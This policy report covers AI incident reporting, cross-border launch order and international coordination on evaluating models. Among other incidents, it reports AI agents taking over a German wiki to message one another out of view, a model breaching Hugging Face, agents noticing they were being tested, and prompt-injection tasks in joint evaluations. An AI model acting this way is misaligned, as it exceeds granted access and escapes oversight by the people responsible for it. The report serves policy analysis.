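Legally required incident reports should eventually depend less on press attention. The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Code of Practice sets deadlines of five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

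The European Union's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024) requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the authorities of the member state where they occurred. Researchers could use these reports to see where harm happened, but the EU has postponed its main obligations for these systems, so reports may be rare until those obligations apply.

The reporting duty had an early test in September 2026, when the Commission confirmed receiving a report from OpenAI. Months earlier, the company's AI agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and written about 18,000 posts, using the site to pass messages to one another. TNW notes that outside researchers discovered the takeover. It also notes that nobody has demonstrated measurable harm, so it is unclear which deadline applied.

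Euractiv reports in *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI filed no formal report on another security incident, known as RubyGems, and that the law isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require one. OpenAI said a model it had never released was mainly responsible for a separate breach of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, considers that breach reportable but warns that future ones may not be. A study of launch order would still have to leave out the Hugging Face breach, because an unreleased model has no launch date.

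California's S.B. 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury. The term covers catastrophic harm, as well as deaths or injuries that result from stolen model weights or loss of control. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, if this materially raises the risk of catastrophe. Neither the GPT-4o update nor Grok's images would normally qualify.

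The public can't get these reports through records requests, according to CalMatters (2025). Starting in 2027, the office will publish a summary, but CalMatters says it will be anonymised, so readers won't know which models were involved. Mengesha and colleagues point out that nobody in the EU has a mandate to combine or publish the reports filed there. Regulators may therefore be able to calculate incident rates that outside researchers can't check.

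### Designing the missing study

The United States now usually has the lighter review, so a study of AI models would reverse the comparison used for devices. One group would contain versions that reached the United States at least 30 days before the EU, including those that never reached the EU. The comparison group would contain versions that reached both within a week of each other.

The outcome would be a withdrawal, rollback or new restriction made for safety reasons within 12 months of the first launch. Reviewers who didn't know the launch order would decide which cases qualified and how serious they were. If the developer replaced a version within the 12 months, follow-up would end at the replacement. The 2016 device study could follow every product for at least five years, but few AI models stay in use that long.

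The researchers would have to control for the developer, the number of users and what the model can do. GovAI found that models that handle images seem to face greater barriers in Europe, and the Grok case shows that image features can cause harm. Such models could reach Europe late and be more prone to restrictions even if lighter review caused neither.

*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) describes a way to calculate how strong an unmeasured factor would have to be to explain a result. For an observed risk ratio RR, the threshold is

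E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

The device study's 27% and 14% give an RR of 1.93 and an E of about 3.3. An unmeasured factor could explain the whole difference only if it was associated with both launch order and recalls by a ratio of at least 3.3. Some factors are that strong; for example, if Meta made a fifth of the releases in GovAI's data, its models were more than three times as likely as the others to be late or missing in the EU.

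A fault can also delay a launch. If American users discover a serious problem in the second week, the developer may postpone the European launch until it has fixed the model. The model then counts as US-first because it was faulty. Researchers could avoid this by using launch dates that developers announced in advance, where these exist.

The number of releases needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

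where p₁ and p₂ are the shares with a recall. To tell 27% from 14% with 80% power at the 5% level, the study would need about 150 releases in each group. GovAI's data contain about 41 that were late or missing in the EU. Comparing them with all of the roughly 334 others would give about an even chance of detecting the difference. To reach 80% at the same ratio of late to prompt releases, researchers would need about 100 late releases and 800 others, or some 19 years of releases at the average pace of four a month.

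Even this may be optimistic, because a 27% recall rate seems high for AI models under any strict definition. If the rates were 5% and 2.6%, closer to the share of AI medical devices that makers have recalled in the United States, the study would need nearly 1,000 releases in each group. Releases from the same company also share staff and testing methods, so 41 releases from four developers provide less information than 41 from separate companies.

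### Why simultaneous launches leave little to compare

Collecting more recent releases would hardly help, because few of them are late. The formula applied earlier to AI medical devices requires more recalls when few products launched first under lighter review. With 11% of releases in that group, a study would need about 71 recalls to detect a hazard ratio of 2.9, compared with about 30 for the devices. No publicly released model in GovAI's data was late in the first five months of 2026, so no number of recalls would be enough for a study of that period alone.

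The late launches also allow less comparison between places than the device launches did. Once a hosted model reaches Europe, people there generally use the same version as Americans and get corrections at the same time. Harm can therefore differ between the two places mainly during the head start, which was 71 days for the Claude 3 Opus web app and typically 36 months for the riskiest devices.

A short delay can still protect people in the stricter jurisdiction. If OpenAI had released the GPT-4o update in Europe a week later than in the United States, it would have discovered the fault before any European used the new version. A recall rate per model would not capture this benefit, because it would record one rollback either way. To measure it, researchers would need to divide the harm in each country by the amount of use there, and no public source provides both figures.

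## International coordination on how AI models are evaluated

If two countries ran the same safety review, a developer could not get a lighter one by choosing between them. Governments can therefore reduce regulatory arbitrage by making their reviews more alike or by accepting each other's. Medical device regulators have worked on this for much longer than AI regulators.

### What device regulators harmonised

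The International Medical Device Regulators Forum is a voluntary group that includes the regulators of the United States, the EU, Japan and China. It publishes documents that members can adopt, such as common terms for reporting faults, but it doesn't approve devices. Its *Medical Device Regulatory Audit Reports* is one of the documents behind the Medical Device Single Audit Program. Others cover which organisations may carry out the audits and how they must train their auditors.

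Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program, an approved auditor can inspect a device maker once, and regulators in the United States, Canada, Australia, Brazil and Japan can all use the report. The audit covers how the company designs, makes and tracks its devices, not whether a particular device is safe enough to sell. Regulators give the reports different weight. BSI's *Medical Device Single Audit Program*, a guide from a firm that sells these audits, explains that Canada accepts no other kind from makers that sell there. Australia counts a report as part of its evidence, and Brazil uses it as an input to its own assessments.

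Nobody appears to have measured whether the programme changed launch order or recall rates. The programme probably had little effect on launch order, because it reduces repeated inspections but doesn't change each country's clinical trial requirements. Those requirements were probably the main reason high-risk devices used to reach Europe years before the United States.

Britain plans to go further and rely on other countries' approval decisions. The MHRA, its medicines and devices regulator, has confirmed that medical devices with 510(k) clearance, de novo authorisation or premarket approval in the United States should get a faster route to the British market from 2027. The device must match the version authorised abroad and have English labels and a suitable plug, among other conditions in the UK government's *Statement of policy intent*. This reliance is one-way, but the law firm Reed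 Smith reports that the MHRA and the FDA agreed in April 2026 to explore mutual recognition, under which the FDA would also accept British approvals.

The British routes haven't opened, so they can't yet have affected launches or safety. Australia's regulator can also rely on FDA approval, and most AI devices listed in both Australia and the United States appeared on the American list first, which suggests what may happen in Britain. Reliance can shorten the wait in the second country, but a company that uses it has to launch somewhere else first.

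A country that relies on another regulator's approval also accepts the gaps in that regulator's review. Burges Salmon's *MHRA confirms international reliance routes* reports that Britain dropped its plan to exclude software with the FDA's 510(k) clearance from its reliance routes. For about a quarter of the AI devices on the FDA's list in August 2024, the public documents reported no clinical performance study. Britain would still review some of the newest products itself, since the MHRA wants its domestic route to concentrate on innovative, first-to-market devices, including AI.

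The CE mark is a much older example of countries accepting each other's approvals, since a certificate from any notified body lets a manufacturer sell a medical device throughout the European market. Nobody has shown that manufacturers' choice of notified body caused the higher recall rate among devices approved first in Europe, but the EU was worried enough about uneven standards to make every notified body requalify under the Medical Device Regulation (MDR).

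### The network of AI institutes

The closest AI equivalent to the device forum is the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a network of government institutes that began in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, a press release from Britain's DSIT, presents the change as a renewed focus on the science of evaluation. The new name omits "safety", though the network's joint tests had focused on methods from the start.

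In the first joint exercise, in late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes each tested Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives the scores each institute obtained on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions.

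| Institute | Maths score | Reading score |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| Britain | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 |

Singapore's first maths score was 6.5 points below the American one, although both institutes put the same worked examples in their prompts. After sharing code and transcripts, the institutes traced the differences to how their software picked out the model's final answer and how much text it let the model write. Correcting this cut the model's apparent error rate in Singapore's test from 10.1% to 3.8%.

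The reading scores differed because the teams chose to prompt the model differently. The American team told the model to reason step by step and spent time improving the prompt, while the other two gave basic instructions. Either approach can be right, because a carefully built prompt shows what a model can do and a basic one may be closer to ordinary use.

Developers could exploit these differences. For example, a law might require extra safeguards for any model that scores above 80 on a test of some dangerous skill. If scores varied as much as they did on the reading test, the same model would need the safeguards in the United States but not in Britain or Singapore. A developer would then prefer to be tested by the institute that tried least hard to bring out the model's abilities.

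Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise, which the network presented in Paris in February 2025. It tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

### Testing AI agents

The third exercise tested agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks using software tools. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its two parts. In the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, Singapore ran 156 tasks in each of nine languages on two models. Depending on the language, one model passed 33% to 57% of the tasks and the other 14% to 35%. With so few tasks per language, a pass rate near 46% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way.

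Two other AI models graded the agents, and people then graded the same work. The AI and human grades differed on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the language and the AI grader, and the AI graders were usually more lenient. The human graders also disagreed with one another, for example over whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. The report gives two English pass rates for the same model, 57% in Canada's section and 60% in France's.

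When Canada's institute tested the agents in Farsi, one model leaked less information than it did in English, apparently because it was worse at following the malicious instructions hidden in its tasks. The institute expects such models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language. A test result can therefore go out of date even if the model's safeguards stay the same.

In the other part of the exercise, Britain, the EU's AI Office and Australia tested the hacking skills of two open models. On one set of tasks, faults in the test environment, such as missing files, turned up in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. A more capable model might have found a way around these faults, but they may still have made both models look less capable, and therefore safer, than they were.

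The United States did not take part in the third exercise, although the hacking tests used software from CAISI, the American testing body. Other members had limited roles. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined all three published exercises and found that the institutes leading each one also ran the models. Kenya went from labelling results to designing tasks, but there is no record of it running a model. A government that doesn't run the models would have to take other countries' results largely on trust.

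### What the network agrees on

In early 2026, *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, a post by Britain's AI Security Institute, listed eight points on which the members agreed. Most were general, such as setting clear objectives, making tests repeatable and reporting uncertainty. The members had not settled how much of their methods to publish or how to test whole AI systems rather than just the models inside them.

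The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science finished its first guidance that July. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises outside evaluators on tests that a computer can grade. It recommends always scoring answers the same way but allows different prompts for different models when the aim is to find out what each can do. This guidance would have explained the gap in the reading scores without removing it.

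The guidance doesn't cover deliberate attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of agents, tests of how a model tends to behave, studies of how much a model helps people do harm, or how to interpret results. A government would most need these parts to decide whether a model is safe to release. The members plan to work on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

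### The EU code and technical standards

The EU's Code of Practice covers safety in more depth than the network's guidance and has some legal weight, because signing it gives a company an accepted way to show compliance with the AI Act. Independent experts wrote the code, which the Commission published in July 2025. Its transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose AI models, while its safety and security chapter is only for the few whose models carry systemic risk.

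Kroet (2025) reported 26 early signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. By September 2026, the list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had 21, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and the best-known Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, are not on the list. If these companies offer models in the EU, they have to show compliance with the AI Act in some other way.

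The code could have effects outside Europe, because the Brussels effect is most plausible for testing and documentation. The network's guidance also cites the code's requirement that evaluations be valid and reproducible. But the code gives providers much freedom in choosing tests, so two signatories can follow it and still produce results that are hard to compare.

Technical standards bodies are trying to fill in such details. The international bodies ISO and IEC have a joint committee on AI, whose best-known standard covers how an organisation manages AI rather than how dangerous a particular model is. Their European counterparts, CEN and CENELEC, are writing standards to support the AI Act. The US standards agency NIST has drafted guidance on automated testing, AI 800-2, and the network based much of its own guidance on that draft. Standards bodies usually take several years to reach consensus,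 so a leading AI model may be obsolete before they agree on how to test it.

### Talks between governments

The United States and China, home to most of the leading developers, agreed in September 2026 to hold a regular dialogue on AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it was due to meet by November. The governments promised an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents, according to announcements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The dialogue could help in an emergency, but it isn't an agreement on testing.

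On 9 November, ten companies and six countries signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The companies, which include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the declaration sets no shared limits on risk and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

Britain wants a broader agreement, the "Manchester Compact", when it chairs the G20 in 2027. The G20 includes the United States, China and the EU. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims:

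- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
- the public can be confident that AI is a force for good

The third aim is the closest to safety review, but the announcement doesn't specify whether a check would have to happen before release or who could act on a bad result. The AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Britain is putting international agreement ahead of an AI law of its own, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

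*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes a renewed EU push for a global pact through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, after American elections that weakened President Trump. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI.

### Common test methods

The least demanding option is for governments to agree on how to test models while each decides what to do with the results. Developers would then be less able to choose whichever tester gives the most favourable score, but they could still launch first in a country that requires no test.

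Agreeing on methods requires fewer resources than running a regulator, but it still takes skilled people and time. About 70 people contributed to the third joint test, and the institutes translated around 1,200 tasks and 1,000 software tools. The network tested agents in 2025 but still had no joint guidance on them in mid-2026.

There is no sign that common terms or audits changed where device makers launched first, so common test methods probably wouldn't do much to change where AI developers launch either. Their main benefit would be making evidence easier to compare. Even the crash reports that self-driving car companies file with one federal agency are hard to compare, and comparing them would be nearly impossible if each American state defined a crash differently.

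### Shared test results

Governments could also share their test results with each other. This would make it harder for a developer to launch a model in one country after a different country had found a serious fault in it. Sharing could also shorten delays for developers that have to repeat similar tests in several countries.

The evidence from medical devices supports this option better than it supports common audits. Grennan and Town estimate that, for coronary stents, what European doctors learned from American trials offset more than half of the loss from Europe's lighter testing, without any change in European law.

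Sharing information is riskier when it is dangerous or commercially sensitive. UK AISI reports that Canada's institute argues evaluators should be as open as possible but withhold details that could help someone build a weapon or bypass a model's safeguards. The American test for which models count as "covered" is classified, so even allies may not get the details. Governments could still share a short finding, such as whether a model passed and how hard the testers tried to make it fail.

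According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped write the AI Act, objected that the EU had learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face.

### Mutual recognition

Under mutual recognition, a developer that passed one country's review could launch in all the others without waiting for a second review. If the United States had accepted Europe's CE mark for medical devices before 2021, Europe's 36-month lead for the riskiest devices would have largely disappeared, but Americans would also have received devices backed by much weaker evidence.

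Mutual recognition can replace one kind of arbitrage with another, because the developer now chooses a reviewer instead of a market. Suppose each of ten countries has a probability e of wrongly passing a dangerous model. If the developer can keep applying until one country says yes, and the countries' errors are independent, the chance that the model gets through is

P = 1 − (1 − e)¹⁰

If ten countries each have a 5% chance of wrongly approving an unsafe model, and their errors are independent, a developer that applies to all ten has a 40% chance of getting at least one approval. The chance would be lower if the countries tended to make the same mistakes. A simple safeguard is to make applicants disclose earlier refusals, as the EU's Medical Device Regulation requires of device makers that go from one notified body (an organisation that certifies devices) to another.

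Governments currently have few AI approvals to recognise from one another, because the EU, the United States and Britain don't normally require approval before a model launches. As a more limited step, the EU's AI Office could accept a British or American evaluation as part of a developer's evidence, while keeping the right to ask for more. This would save the developer some work. Australia treats audit reports on device makers in much the same way.

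### A common minimum before release

The strongest option is for every participating country to require the same minimum checks before a model launches. This would do the most to reduce arbitrage over launch order, because a developer couldn't avoid those checks by launching elsewhere first. In the earlier example, a ten-week head start in the United States was worth $100 million to a developer. If the common checks accounted for eight of those weeks, the remaining two-week head start would be worth only $20 million.

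An international minimum would also cause the most delay, because people in every country would wait for the checks. If it were too strict, no country could show that a shorter review was safe enough. Governments would also need enough testers. Britain's last budget added £500 million to a package that includes frontier AI testing, cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils.

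Judging by the release record, a common minimum standard for evaluations would bring little immediate benefit, because few models reach the EU late and data protection law seems to have caused most of those delays. Its value would be in preventing developers from shifting deployment to jurisdictions with lighter review, which they might start to do once safety rules become stricter.

Coverage matters more for AI models than it did for devices. A developer could publish an open-weight model in a country outside the agreement, and people everywhere could download it. A minimum standard that applied only at release would also miss models that companies use only internally.

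Self-driving cars in the United States offer a partial precedent. Federal recall rules apply in every state after launch, but they did not stop companies from moving to states with lighter permit requirements before launch. Texas later added requirements, but they were too modest to show how companies would respond to a demanding minimum.

### Would a common standard be too weak?

Governments that need unanimous agreement may settle for whatever the least willing government will accept. The United States and China did not join the Paris Call, even though it sets no shared risk limits. The current American administration is unlikely to accept a binding review before release, since it chose a voluntary one in June 2026.

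One reply is that a minimum doesn't stop any country from asking for more. The EU tightened its medical device rules for all members in 2021, and it could loosen them just as easily, as the proposed revision of the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) shows. The objection is most serious for mutual recognition, where a strict country gives up the right to require more evidence.

Common standards may also favour large companies, which can afford specialists and have more influence over what the standards require. But after the MDR made European review stricter, large medical device makers reported cutting back on new products almost as often as smaller ones. For AI, the EU's main safety duties apply only to the most advanced models, which few small companies build. A small developer that does would probably prefer one set of tests to a different set in each jurisdiction.

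### One mistake everywhere, or too early

If every country uses the same test, they will all miss the same faults. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of dangerous faults. If their errors are independent, both will miss only 4%, but if they use identical methods, both may miss the same 20%. Repeating the same test can still reveal errors. In the first joint test, the institutes found the problem in the maths scores because three teams had run the test separately. Governments could keep some of this protection by agreeing on what to measure and how to report it, while having more than one institute run the tests.

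Some people think it is too soon for common standards. The joint tests support them on pass marks. A pass mark means little when human and AI graders disagree on up to two-fifths of tasks, and some agents in the third exercise showed signs of detecting that they were in a simulation. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports a warning from Britain's AI Security Institute that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems.

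The same warning can be an argument for acting sooner, because governments may need to make decisions about powerful models before the science is ready. A common minimum standard could require developers to test for certain dangers, give outside experts enough time and access, and explain their results, without setting a required score. Governments could then replace the tests as methods improved. But a developer could follow the procedure and still release a dangerous model.

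### Learning from different rules

Different rules can also be useful as an experiment. Nearly all the device evidence exists because Europe and the United States once had different requirements. If both had used the same rules, Hwang and colleagues could not have compared a strict regime with a light one, and Grennan and Town could not have estimated how much testing was worthwhile.

Governments can learn little from differences in their rules unless someone collects comparable data. American states, for example, regulate self-driving cars differently, but there is still no good study of which rules prevent crashes. Common definitions and shared results would make such comparisons easier while leaving governments free to set different requirements. A common minimum would remove some of the differences, and mutual recognition would make their effects harder to measure, because people in strict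 countries would be using products that had passed lighter reviews.

### Faster and more predictable review

Many companies would say that governments should make each review quicker and clearer rather than aim for uniform rules. The UK government's *Response to international reliance UKCA marking and in vitro diagnostic devices consultation* similarly argues that innovators should not be "held back by a complex and unpredictable regulatory system". In MedTech Europe's survey, device makers asked for clear requirements and predictable timelines more often than for freedom to rely on existing evidence.

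Faster FDA review alone would not have kept device makers from launching in Europe first. Jugo's data suggest that more of Europe's lead came from the trials the FDA required than from the time the agency took to decide. Faster review reduces the cost of complying with strict rules, but a company can still save money by launching where regulators require less evidence.

The argument is stronger for AI models. If safety rules delay a European launch, the cause is probably compliance work or uncertainty about enforcement. Clear guidance could reduce both without weakening the rules. The United States has lighter formal rules, but after its sudden order against Anthropic's models in June 2026, a developer might reasonably prefer a stricter review with requirements and an end date it knew in advance.
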